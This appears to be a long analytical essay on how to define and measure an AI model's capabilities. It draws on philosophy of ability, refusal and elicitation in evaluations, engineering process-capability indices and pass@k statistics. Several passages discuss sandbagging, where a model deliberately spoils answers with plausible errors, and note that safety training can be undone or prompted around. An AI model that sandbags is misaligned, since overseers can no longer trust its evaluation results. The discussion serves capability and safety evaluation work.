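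Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what the person has to try. On their act conditional analysis, S can do A if some practically available action B is such that S would do A if S tried to do B. Suppose a gust of wind carries a skilled golfer's ball away from the green. He was able to make the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. The analysis also covers actions that people fail at when they try to do them directly. A healthy man who concentrates on breathing normally for five minutes will probably breathe abnormally, but he will breathe normally if he gets on with some work. The man with the phobia is unable to take the candy because taking it is not practically available to him.

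Roughly, an action is "practically available" if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of achieving the goal, which requires knowing that it is a way. The context determines how much knowledge to assume, which is why the case of Jim and the autopilot button has two answers. Pressing the right button is available to him as a way of turning on the autopilot if we describe the cockpit fully, but not if we describe it only as far as he knows it.

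For general abilities, as opposed to ability on a single occasion, Mandelkern and colleagues require that such an action be available in a "suitable proportion" of normal situations, and they let the context set the proportion. The basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he succeeds only half the time. They compare the sentence "Rats carry bubonic plague", which can be true although only a small proportion of rats do. The definition now includes a success rate but doesn't specify it, and somebody also has to decide which situations are normal. They acknowledge that the account is partly circular, because what people can do affects what it is reasonable for them to decide. They are content to explain how "can" works without reducing it to something simpler. The philosophers Kearl and Wallace accept this circularity in a theory of meaning but not in an account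 of what abilities are. They argue that the best recent conditional theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and they doubt that any conditional theory will escape the problem.

The role of the success rate is plainest in the view that Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, defends. On a simplified version, someone has an ability to do A if this ratio is high enough:

(relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it) / (relevant situations in which S intends to do A)

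The good golfer has a high ratio for easy putts. Bolt has a low ratio for running his record time, but we can reasonably set a low threshold for world records. If the man with the phobia doesn't intend to take a red candy in any of the relevant situations, the ratio is undefined, so Jaster also requires that the person have the intention in at least one of them. The ratio is close to what AI evaluators already calculate, and they would still have to decide how high it must be and which situations are relevant, as they do now.

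These definitions are all about people, but some things that have abilities do not try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that saying an elevator is able to carry 3,000 pounds means, roughly, that enough normal people could do something that would result in it carrying that weight. Applied to language models, "Gemini 2.5 Pro can solve Olympiad problems" would mean that enough normal users could get it to solve them. Before Huang and Yang published their pipeline, most users could not have done so, and afterwards anyone who could run the code had a good chance. The model would have gained a capability while its parameters stayed the same. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result by separating what a model is able to do from what people are able to do with it, and by looking for something in the model's own behaviour that can stand in for trying.

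### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Harding and Sharadin start from a definition that they call orthodox and believe most engineers already have in mind:

A model is able to do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does A across the queries for A.

A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34. A prompting strategy turns the query into text that the model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin use "the model" to mean only the function that scores the next token. They treat the prompting strategy, the sampling procedure and the software that divides text into tokens as background conditions.

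This definition already includes both reliability and elicitation. "Reliably" rules out flukes, and "some set of background conditions" means that failure under a bad prompt does not count against the model. Harding and Sharadin reject it because a model can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Their example is Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the ones in poor condition. In a real case they cite, McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three crude rules largely explained the high scores of the language model BERT on tests of logical inference. One rule was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

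Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition:

A model is able to do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does A across the queries for A when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing A.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the condition after "if", and say it doesn't matter whether the system is really trying. They have in mind explanation by purpose, as when we say that a woman crossed the road to post a letter. A good explanation of this kind predicts what would have happened in other circumstances, such as that she would probably not have crossed if there had been a postbox on her side.

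Their behavioural test for trying applies the same idea to prompts. The output must change when someone alters the prompt in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant to the task. A model can pass the test and still give a wrong answer, just as a person can try to add two numbers and make a mistake.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the test with three prompts that all lead a model to answer 57. The table gives the answers expected from a model that can add and follows instructions.

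| Prompt | Answer if 24 replaces 23 | Answer if "plus" replaces "+" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The same question, after an instruction to answer 57 whatever the user asks | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
| The same question, after an instruction to give a random number between 50 and 60 | Some number from 50 to 60 | Some number from 50 to 60 | No, because the answer can change when only the wording does |

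An evaluator can also directly test the rival explanation that the model is merely repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, its answer should change when the instruction contains a different number and stay the same when "say" replaces "output".

Even testing whether a model is trying requires a decision about reliability, as the random-number prompt shows. If the model picks each whole number from 50 to 60 equally often, it has a one in eleven chance of answering 57 again after a harmless rewording, and the evaluator may conclude that it was adding. With three rewordings, the chance that it answers 57 every time falls to 1 in 1,331. But a model that does try to add and makes occasional errors may also change its answer, and so appear not to be trying. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many rewordings to use and how many changed answers to allow.

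The evaluator also needs to choose the alterations well. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers but leaves the sum at 57, so a perfect adder would give the same answer and fail the first part of the test, read literally. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782 to the original question, change its answer when the numbers changed, and keep it when only the wording did. It would pass as trying to add. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for alterations on which rival explanations predict different answers. The pair 24 and 33 is useful for this because the adder's answer stays at 57 while the multiplier's changes to 792. But this works only for explanations the evaluator has thought of.

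The second part of the test needs adjusting for open-ended tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro may write a different proof each time it gets the same prompt, so "the same output" cannot mean the same text. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test is coarse, noting that in translation, for instance, any change to the input may matter to the task, which leaves no harmless change to try. They also accept that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that never differ in behaviour, such as understanding a sentence and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They suggest looking at the computations inside the model in such cases, and present the behavioural test as one way among others to apply their definition.

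### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model and collect the outputs.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to determine which outputs show the model trying to do the task, and discard the others.
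5. Conclude that the model is able to do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it tried. Otherwise, conclude that it is not able to.

The negative conclusion in step 5 is riskier than the positive one because the definition covers every possible set of background conditions, and an evaluator can test only a few. Someone who followed the protocol with Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025, using several ordinary prompts and no pipeline, might have concluded that the model could not solve the Olympiad problems.

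Step 4 changes what the success rate measures. If we count only successes that result from trying, the ordinary success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(trying) × P(success, given trying)

The protocol measures the second factor, while the first is a propensity, or how likely the model is to try. Separating the two helps to classify elicitation methods. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in the prompt works partly by getting the model to try the intended task instead of something else. They say that prompting it to reason step by step before answering raises the second factor without changing the first.

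The condition about trying also limits which prompts an evaluator may use. Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions that suit it best, even if the prompts differ. The condition rules out prompts that contain the answer, because a model that copies the answer is not trying to solve the problem, so the protocol discards its output. The condition is less helpful when the prompt only gives a hint. When Huang and Yang told Gemini 2.5 Pro to use induction, its proof still depended on the details of the problem, so by the behavioural test it was probably trying to prove the theorem. The definition does not settle whether it needed a hint that a fair test should not allow.

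### Refusals, filters and models that never try

The definition is most useful for models that refuse. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 1,000 phishing emails, and the model refuses 950 times and writes 50 emails, of which 45 are convincing. Its success rate across all requests is 4.5%. A stock refusal is the same whoever the email is meant to deceive, so it fails the first part of the behavioural test and the protocol discards it. The success rate among the 50 emails that remain is 90%.

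Harding and Sharadin argue that 90% is the better guide to capability when the refusals come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. This training changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further fine-tuning can easily undo it, and suitable prompts can get round it. This suggests that the model has become less likely to try but has lost little of its skill. A developer who took 4.5% as a sign of safety would underestimate what the model could do if someone found a prompt that avoided the refusals.

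But the 90% depends on which requests the model attempted. If it wrote only the simplest emails, the figure overstates its ability to write the hard ones it refused. A success rate based on very few attempts is also weak evidence. A model that succeeds on 55% of its attempts has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding on all of the first five. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

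A stock refusal is also easy to recognise, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to detect. A model might answer 60% of its sums correctly and deliberately spoil the rest with plausible errors. Its answers would depend on the numbers and seldom on the wording, so it would look like a model that tries to add but isn't very good at it. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows for this in principle, because the spoiled answers are best explained as aimed at something other than adding. But an evaluator using the behavioural test would be unlikely to detect the sandbagging without finding conditions in which the model stopped spoiling its answers.

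The definition deals well with the perfect content filter, which masks the model's ability. Mandelkern and colleagues say that a person who cannot remove the bubble wrap from a vase cannot break the vase right now, but still has the general ability to break it. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce the harmful text but lacks the ability when deployed with the filter. Both claims can be true, and which one matters depends on the decision. The claim about the deployed product may be enough for an ordinary customer, but a developer deciding how carefully to guard the model's parameters from thieves should look at the general ability.

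Conversely, a model that has memorised a set of answers may be adequate in a product where users never ask anything else. Harding and Sharadin would say that it has the specific ability in that setting without the general one.

A model that never tries, whatever the prompt, is a harder case. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. Their definition may imply that the model still has it because, as in Lehrer's candy example, it might be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They are unsure whether such a conditional is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying". The protocol can't settle the question either, since step 4 discards every output and leaves nothing from which to calculate a success rate.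 It would also be a mistake to treat the conditional as true just because there are no failed attempts, since a model that refused every request would then count as able to do everything.

Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the act conditional analysis. On this analysis, the model can produce hate speech only if some action is practically available to it that would typically result in hate speech if the model tried it. For a system that only writes text, they measure an action's availability by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. This gives the right answer if "available" means reasonably probable. But softmax sampling gives every text some probability, so someone has to decide, as with the possibility definition, how improbable an action must be to count as unavailable.

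Fine-tuning might restore the behaviour even if no prompt could. Strictly, the result would be a different model, but Harding and Sharadin say that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They also say that the computing power needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. The word "can" is similarly ambiguous in ordinary language. As Mandelkern and colleagues note, "John can speak Greek" may mean that he speaks it fluently or that, unlike an ape, he could learn it. Someone who says that a model can design pathogens should make clear whether they mean the model as it is or what it could become with training.

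### Reliability and elicitation in the definition

Harding and Sharadin define a model's capability by what it would do if it tried, but their definition still depends on reliability and elicitation. The model must "reliably" succeed when it tries, and it must do so under "some set of background conditions", which someone has to find. Harding and Sharadin set no reliability threshold and say that the right one depends on the capability. For something as harmful as hate speech, a single case may be enough to cause concern.

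The definition does remove the dependence on any one prompt and on how often the model makes the attempt. This is an improvement because a model doesn't lose a capability when a user words a request badly, and a refusal isn't mistaken for an inability.

Several definitions from 2026 don't require that the system try. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and avoids inferring intentions from outputs. This makes the elicitation method explicit, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the test. However, a model that refuses every request under one protocol would lack the capability, then gain it under another that got past the refusals. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* has a similar difficulty, because it defines capability only by the probability that the model solves a task. Training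 a model to refuse lowers that probability even if the skill is intact.

The omission could cause problems when test results guide further training, as in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. Suppose a model knows the answers to questions about drug doses but consistently refuses to give them. Its results on those questions would be consistently poor, and a team that did not separate refusals from failed attempts might train it on more pharmacology.

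Evaluators still have a reasonable case for avoiding the word "trying". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, argues that many of these studies describe models in terms of human beliefs and desires without enough evidence. It questions, for example, whether a system with no single identity can pretend to be something else. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Harding and Sharadin's notion, because an evaluator can apply the notion by changing prompts and comparing outputs. But readers told that a model "did not try" may well assume that it decided not to. Evaluators could avoid this misunderstanding by reporting refusals and off-task answers instead.

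It is also possible to keep the comparison of explanations and drop the word. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes that evaluators assign probabilities to hypotheses about how a model computes its answers and revise them as results come in. In a simple form, the rule is:

P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × Σₐ P(d | h, a) P(a)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as "the model adds the numbers", *d* is the observed result, and *a* stands for other factors that affect performance. Suppose the model is instructed to answer 57 whatever the user asks, and it still answers 57 when 24 replaces 23 in the question. A model that adds with a 5% error rate would give this answer at most 5% of the time, while a model that repeats the number in the instruction would almost always give it. The result therefore shifts the odds towards repetition by a factor of about 20 or more.

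Elicitation enters this calculation through *a*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. A child may fail such a test because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet give a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. An evaluator who thinks such an obstacle is likely should treat a failure as weak evidence of incapacity. If the evaluator has removed the obstacle, for example by comparing the probabilities directly, the same failure is much stronger evidence.

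## How capability is defined for machines, materials and factories

Harding and Sharadin had to find a substitute for trying before they could apply their definition to language models. Most things don't need one, because nobody expects them to try. For example, a glass can break, an enzyme can digest a protein and a bridge can bear ten tonnes. Engineers have been defining the capability of machines since the 1950s. Manufacturers included consistency in the definition, while a committee advising the US Air Force tried to separate capability from whether the equipment is working.

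### Powers of things that do not act

Whether a bridge has an ability depends partly on how the word is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "power" for anything a thing or person might do or undergo, and reserves "ability" for a power that relates an agent to an action. Powers include dispositions, such as fragility, and affordances (the uses a thing offers), such as the walkability of a trail. The definition of ability also excludes some human powers. Speaking French is an ability, but understanding it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action.

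Ordinary English is less strict. People say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, that a particle detector will be able to find a new particle, and that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction. Mandelkern and colleagues explain what an elevator can carry by what people could do with it. Their explanation doesn't work for the asteroid, which could cause the extinction because of its mass and speed, even if no human action would make any difference.

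If language models are not agents, they may still have powers of the kind that enzymes have, and "capability" can cover both these powers and agents' abilities. There may still be a real difference between the two. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter propose that abilities differ from other powers in being adaptive, which depends on how someone exercises them and not only on whether they succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro revises a proof after listing its faults, and an enzyme does nothing comparable. A definition of capability can leave open whether that is enough to make the model an agent.

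"This glass can break" and "this bridge can carry ten tonnes" require different success rates. One break proves the first claim, but if a bridge held one ten-tonne lorry and collapsed under the next, engineers would have been wrong to rate it at ten tonnes. Neither sentence states a success rate, so listeners infer one from what is at stake. A single leak is enough to show that a model can leak a password, because one leak can do damage. A model that can keep a company's accounts has to do so reliably.

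### Operating conditions as a kind of elicitation

One can measure the degree of a disposition such as fragility by how strong a trigger it needs. A wine glass that breaks at a tap is more fragile than a mug that breaks only when it falls from a table. One can also strike many similar glasses equally hard and count how many break. The two measures can rank AI systems differently. A model that proves theorems only in an elaborate pipeline needs a strong trigger, but inside the pipeline it may succeed more often than a model that needs only a plain request.

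Vetter and Jaster describe two cases from the literature on dispositions that show how a test can mislead evaluators. In the first, a safety device switches off a live wire as soon as anyone touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but a person who touched it would find no current. Similarly, a company might pass every request about explosives to a weaker model, and a tester who sent only such requests would learn nothing about the stronger one. In the second case, a concrete block has a bomb attached that goes off when someone strikes the block. The block would break if struck, but only because of the bomb, so it is not fragile. Similarly, if a scaffold finds a finished proof online and hands it to a model, the model's output of that proof does not show that it can prove theorems.

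Operating conditions often matter for a material in the way that elicitation matters for a model. The enzyme pepsin digests protein in the strong acid of the stomach but does very little in neutral water. A chemist who tested it only in neutral water and concluded that it cannot digest protein would make the same mistake as an evaluator who judged a model by one bad prompt. The acid also unfolds the protein, which makes it easier to cut, so the acid helps with the digestion itself, as a hint helps with solving a mathematics problem.

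A chemist measuring an enzyme's activity knows which conditions are likely to matter, such as acidity and temperature, and can test several values of each. Activity usually changes smoothly between those values, so a modest number of tests will show roughly where the enzyme works best. Prompts for an AI system don't lie on a scale like this. The results from two prompts are little help in predicting the result from a third, and nobody can rule out that a prompt not yet written would work much better.

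The relevant conditions are sometimes unusual and demanding. An army officer may ask whether a bridge can bear a company of soldiers marching in step, and the answer may be no even though the bridge carries heavier traffic every day. Similarly, an evaluator may ask what a model would do under a determined attack. In both cases, "it can" or "it cannot" means little until someone states the conditions.

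### Process capability

ISO 9000:2015, the international standard for quality management, defines capability as an object's ability to produce something that meets the requirements set for it. ERA's *Capability*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces this definition, and IUPAC's *capability* shows that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry adopted the same wording in 2021. The definition gives no success rate or conditions. It can stay this general because a note refers readers to another standard, ISO 3534-2, for the statistical terms of process capability.

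NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the US standards agency, gives the two formulas that factories use most:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ]

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, the largest and smallest values that the design allows. The process's output has mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the output varies around the mean.

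Suppose a lathe makes shafts whose diameter is allowed to differ from the design by up to 0.03 mm either way, and the standard deviation is 0.005 mm. The permitted range is 0.06 mm wide, so Cp is 0.06/0.03, or 2. If tool wear then moves the mean by 0.01 mm, Cp stays at 2, because the shafts vary no more than before. But the nearer limit is now 0.02 mm from the mean, so Cpk is 0.02/0.015, or 1.33. According to NIST's table, the centred process would produce about two faulty shafts per billion. After the drift it would produce about 32 per million, assuming that the diameters follow a normal distribution.

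If the mean moved by 0.05 mm instead, nearly every shaft would be faulty, but Cp would still be 2. *Process Capability Indices* (Baudin, 2023) therefore describes Cp as a measure of repeatability. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is repeatable in this sense. Cpk is the better guide to capability because it also depends on where the output falls.

Capability in this sense also depends on the requirement. If a customer tightens the tolerance to ±0.01 mm, the centred lathe's Cp falls from 2 to 0.67 and about 4.6% of its shafts count as faulty, although the lathe itself has not changed. In the same way, an unchanged model becomes less capable in this sense when an evaluator adopts a stricter success condition.

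Baudin reports that large carmakers require a Cpk above 1.33 even for non-critical features, and above 1.66 or 2 for critical ones. The number of features on a part helps explain these strict requirements. A car's transmission case has 2,250 critical dimensions. If each had a Cp of 1, with 0.27% out of tolerance, and the errors were independent, only about 0.2% of the cases would have every dimension right. With a Cp of 1.33, about 87% would. The same problem arises in a long programming task where every step has to be right.

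The indices also depend on something like elicitation. Western Electric's 1956 quality handbook, which Baudin quotes, defined process capability as the natural behaviour of a process after unnatural disturbances are eliminated. The statistician W. Edwards Deming held that a process has "no measurable capability unless it is in statistical control", meaning that only its everyday causes of variation remain. The standards body ASTM likewise requires a study of whether a process is in control before any evaluation of its capability. An engineer who finds a cracked tool or a bad batch of steel therefore fixes the problem before measuring capability.

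This suggests that AI evaluators should remove whatever interferes with a model but add nothing that would improve it. The rule would sensibly permit repairing a faulty tool connection and forbid supplying a hint. It is harder to apply to the two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, because a factory can check its production records to see what is normal for a lathe, but a new model has no comparable history. If a model normally keeps its private reasoning between moves, the official scaffold interfered by discarding it. If a minimal interface is normal, OpenAI's scaffold added something.

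Factories account for disturbances that they fail to remove. In the 1990s the American car industry asked for a Cpk of at least 1.33 from stable processes. For chronically unstable processes whose output still met the specification, it asked for at least 1.67 on a separate index, Ppk, which measures performance using the variation over a long period. ISO's *Statistical methods in process management* (2026) still pairs "capability and performance" in its title. An AI developer could similarly report both what a model does when everything around it works and what users have been getting.

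Sorting causes more trouble for the indices. As Baudin explains, chipmakers test each processor at the highest speed first, then at lower speeds, and sell it in the fastest class that it passes. Every customer gets a good chip, although the production line cannot aim for a particular speed. Suppose the output after sorting is spread evenly across the permitted range. Then σ is the width of the range divided by √12, and

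Cp = √12 / 6 ≈ 0.58

By the usual standard this process is incapable, even though all the units are good after sorting. Huang and Yang's pipeline also sorts its output, delivering a proof only after it passes five checks. Whether the factory is capable depends on whether sorting counts as part of the process, just as the Olympiad result depends on whether checking counts as part of the system. A buyer can reasonably count the sorting if the test is accurate and enough units are good. Anyone who plans to use the production line or the model without sorting needs a separate figure for the unsorted output.

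### Capability given the state of the system

In September 1963 the US Air Force Systems Command formed the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee, or WSEIAC, to find a way of predicting how well new systems would perform. The committee worked mostly with calculations, since many weapons could be used only once and a fully realistic test would have meant a war. WSEIAC's *Final Summary Report* (1965) divides effectiveness into three parts:

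- Availability is the condition of the system at the start of a mission that may be called for at any time.
- Dependability is the condition of the system during the mission, given its condition at the start.
- Capability measures the mission's results, given the system's condition while the mission lasts.

The glossary words the last definition differently, calling capability a measure of the system's ability to achieve the mission objectives, again given its condition. The change from "results" to "ability" matters because results can be counted, while "ability" is nearly a synonym for "capability". Both wordings leave out reliability, which the glossary defines separately as the probability that an item performs a required function without failure, under specified conditions, for a specified time.

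One of the committee's examples is a fighter-bomber that has to take off at once and deliver a weapon within 500 feet of its target. Availability covers whether the aircraft is ready to take off, and dependability covers whether its electronics keep working in flight. Bombs scatter even when nothing has broken, so capability includes a success rate, the chance that the bomb lands within 500 feet.

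The committee's calculation for a missile launcher treats capability in the same way. It writes R for the product of one missile's dependability and capability, and K for the number of missiles per launcher. If the launcher is available, the probability that at least one missile destroys the target is:

p = 1 − (1 − R)ᴷ

With R at 0.6 and two missiles, p is 0.84. The same formula gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts by an AI system succeeds, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Capability has to be a probability here for the product to make sense. So the model measures capability on the condition that nothing breaks down, but still counts misses. Harding and Sharadin's protocol similarly excludes refusals but counts failed attempts.

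Capability could be defined without reliability only if the state of the system determined the result. An analyst could achieve this by describing the state, including the wind, the pilot's aim and the exact moment of release, in enough detail to settle whether the bomb hits. But the aircraft would then be fully capable in some states and incapable in others. Saying that it can hit the target because it does so in some state would return to the possibility definition, which counts flukes as capability.

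Separating capability from reliability helps people find what to repair. A developer whose system fails because a tool connection drops out needs to do different work from one whose model makes algebra mistakes. But more failures count as capability failures for a language model than for an aircraft, because a model can write a false step in a proof while the hardware, software and tools all work as intended. Taking the server's condition as given would exclude very few of these errors.

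Reporting the parts separately can also hide a poor overall result. A then-recent Air Force document stated its minimum requirements as separate probabilities and performance limits. WSEIAC combined them and found that they would have accepted a system that worked less than four times in a hundred. For example, three probabilities of one in three multiply to about 3.7%.

Other military users defined capability differently. Tillman, Hwang and Kuo (1980) surveyed effectiveness models from the US Air Force, Army and Navy, and found that each used different attributes. Their list has separate entries for capability, reliability and human performance. By contrast, SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, defines capability in defence as an outcome available to the user once systems are deployed and fully supported, including with trained people. By that definition,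 a missile without a trained crew provides no capability, and a measure of capability includes the operators' skill. Applied to AI, the definition would count the prompt writer as part of the system.

### Capabilities as dispositions that matter to someone

None of these engineering definitions distinguishes a thing's capabilities from its other dispositions. In *Capabilities*, Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this as part of an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of things that lets databases share information. They define a capability as a disposition in whose realisation some organism or group of organisms has, or had, an interest. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws, but it also has the capability to open paint cans if people want to use it that way. An old heater encased in concrete keeps its capability as long as its mechanism is intact.

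The definition contains no success rate. Beverley and colleagues say that capabilities are realised to different degrees, but their example is a car stereo whose signal may be more or less clear. This concerns the quality of a performance, whereas reliability is how often an acceptable performance occurs. The definition still refers to triggering conditions in general terms, because a disposition in their ontology is realised when its bearer is in some special physical circumstances, which they do not have to list.

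This is probably adequate for a catalogue that an emergency manager might use to find out who can operate a particular machine. It is too permissive for an evaluation because it would count a computer running the random program UNIFORM as capable of producing proofs. The computer will very occasionally print a correct proof, and mathematicians have an interest in proofs. Beverley and colleagues could reply that the relevant interests are only in what people can causally bring about. But excluding UNIFORM on that ground would again require a minimum success rate.

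The reference to interests is still useful because it explains why we don't list every string a model might print as a separate capability. It also covers harmful capabilities. Beverley and colleagues accept that a brain tumour has capabilities if the patient's enemies have an interest in what it does. In the same way, a disposition to write malware counts as a capability because criminals want malware, whatever the developer intended. A model may also gain a capability without changing, when somebody finds a use for what it already does. An evaluator who wants a stable property should therefore name the task and leave out whether anyone currently wants it done.

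Beverley and colleagues' ontology also supports a sensible distinction between creating a capability and bringing one out, but only if one adds that the stored parameters are the part of the machine that matters. In the ontology, a disposition can begin or cease to exist only if its bearer changes physically. With the added assumption, fine-tuning can create a capability because it changes the parameters, while a prompt leaves them alone and can only trigger a capability that was already there. The assumption is needed because Beverley and colleagues hold that software, being a copyable pattern, has no capabilities of its own and that only the hardware running it does, and a prompt changes the physical state of that hardware's memory.

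### Applying the engineering definitions to AI systems

Stating the requirement and the operating conditions carries over easily to AI. So does checking that a system is working normally before measuring it, although somebody has to decide what "normally" means. The arithmetic of process capability carries over much less well, because a lathe makes the same shaft thousands of times, while a model seldom gets the same task twice. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark may have a 60% chance of solving each problem, or it may always solve six problems in ten and never solve the others. Only repeated attempts at each problem can distinguish these cases.

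Measuring a shaft also gives more information than a pass-or-fail test of a model. The diameter shows how close the shaft came to the limit, so an engineer can estimate a fault rate of 32 per million from 100 shafts, the minimum sample size that NIST generally recommends for capability studies. The estimate is uncertain and assumes that diameters still follow a normal distribution far from the mean. If a model passes 100 pass-or-fail tests, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. Partial marks would help, but no accepted scale measures how far a flawed proof is from a correct one.

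In another respect, models are easier to study than machines, because copies of a model's parameters are identical and stay that way, while two lathes of the same design differ slightly and both wear out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if it depends only on a person's internal makeup, and wide if it also depends on their surroundings. Exact duplicates share all their narrow abilities, so two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same narrow capabilities even if only one is running in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

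A narrow capability is perhaps the best candidate for a property of the model alone, but we still have to describe it by what the model would do in particular conditions, just as we describe pepsin by what it does in acid.

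## Choosing how often the system must succeed

Under fixed conditions, a language model's chance of solving a given problem, p, stays the same, but sampling makes its results vary between runs. Anyone who says that the model can solve the problem has to decide how high p must be. Evaluators often make this decision implicitly when they choose a formula to summarise repeated attempts.

### Three ways to summarise repeated attempts

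The simplest summary is the mean success rate, which averages p over all the tasks in a benchmark. Two other formulas describe what happens over k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Pass@k has the same form as WSEIAC's missile calculation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 97.3% and its pass^3 is 34.3%.

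Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run the system n times on a task and count the successes, c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimators:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The first estimator gives the share of possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. There are 120 possible groups of three. One contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3.

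El Filali and Bedar put the observed rate straight into the formula for pass^k, which would give 34.3% here. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if a system's true success rate on a task is 50%, its pass^2 is 25%. If the system is run twice, the shortcut gives 100% if both runs succeed, 25% if one does and 0% if neither does. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these estimates average 37.5%.

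### Two models that average 50%

A mean success rate doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks. If Model A always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the others, while Model B solves every task half the time, both average 50%, but their pass@k and pass^k scores differ when k is greater than 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 50% | 50% |
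| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

More attempts don't change Model A's results. Model B has a 1 in 256 chance of failing all eight attempts at a task, and the same chance of succeeding in all eight. To get these figures, an evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because applying it to the overall mean of 50% would give 99.6% for both models.

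Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, though people also misread it as the chance of handling k different requests in a row. Both models have a 12.5% chance of solving every task in a random draw of three from a large benchmark, although Model A's pass^3 is 50%. Model A's failures are predictable, so a user who has learned which half of the tasks it solves can send the rest elsewhere.

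Real systems fall between these extremes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 software engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 had a mean success rate of 43.5% and solved 29.2% of the tasks all three times. If it had the same chance of success on every task, as Model B does, it would have solved about 8% of them all three times. If it were like Model A, it would have solved 43.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 in a minimal scaffold had a mean success rate of 31.8% and solved 21.1% of the tasks all three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had almost the same mean, 31.6%, but solved 14.4% all three times.

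### Whether pass@k measures capability

El Filali and Bedar state that pass@k measures capability and pass^k measures reliability. The idea behind this is sensible, since a system that has produced a correct proof once is evidently able to produce one, and how regularly it does so seems to be a separate question. If they were right, capability could also be defined without reference to reliability, because evaluators could measure each with its own formula.

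But for any one task, both formulas use the same p and rise as p rises. They differ in how high p has to be before the result is high. One way to see this is to compare the success rates per attempt that bring each formula to 50%.

| k | Success rate at which pass@k is 50% | Success rate at which pass^k is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 64 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

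An evaluator who reports pass@64 as capability is choosing a reliability requirement of roughly 1%. That may be a good choice, but k = 8 would make the requirement about eight times as strict. As k grows without limit, the required success rate falls towards zero and pass@k becomes the possibility definition, under which even the random program UNIFORM can prove theorems.

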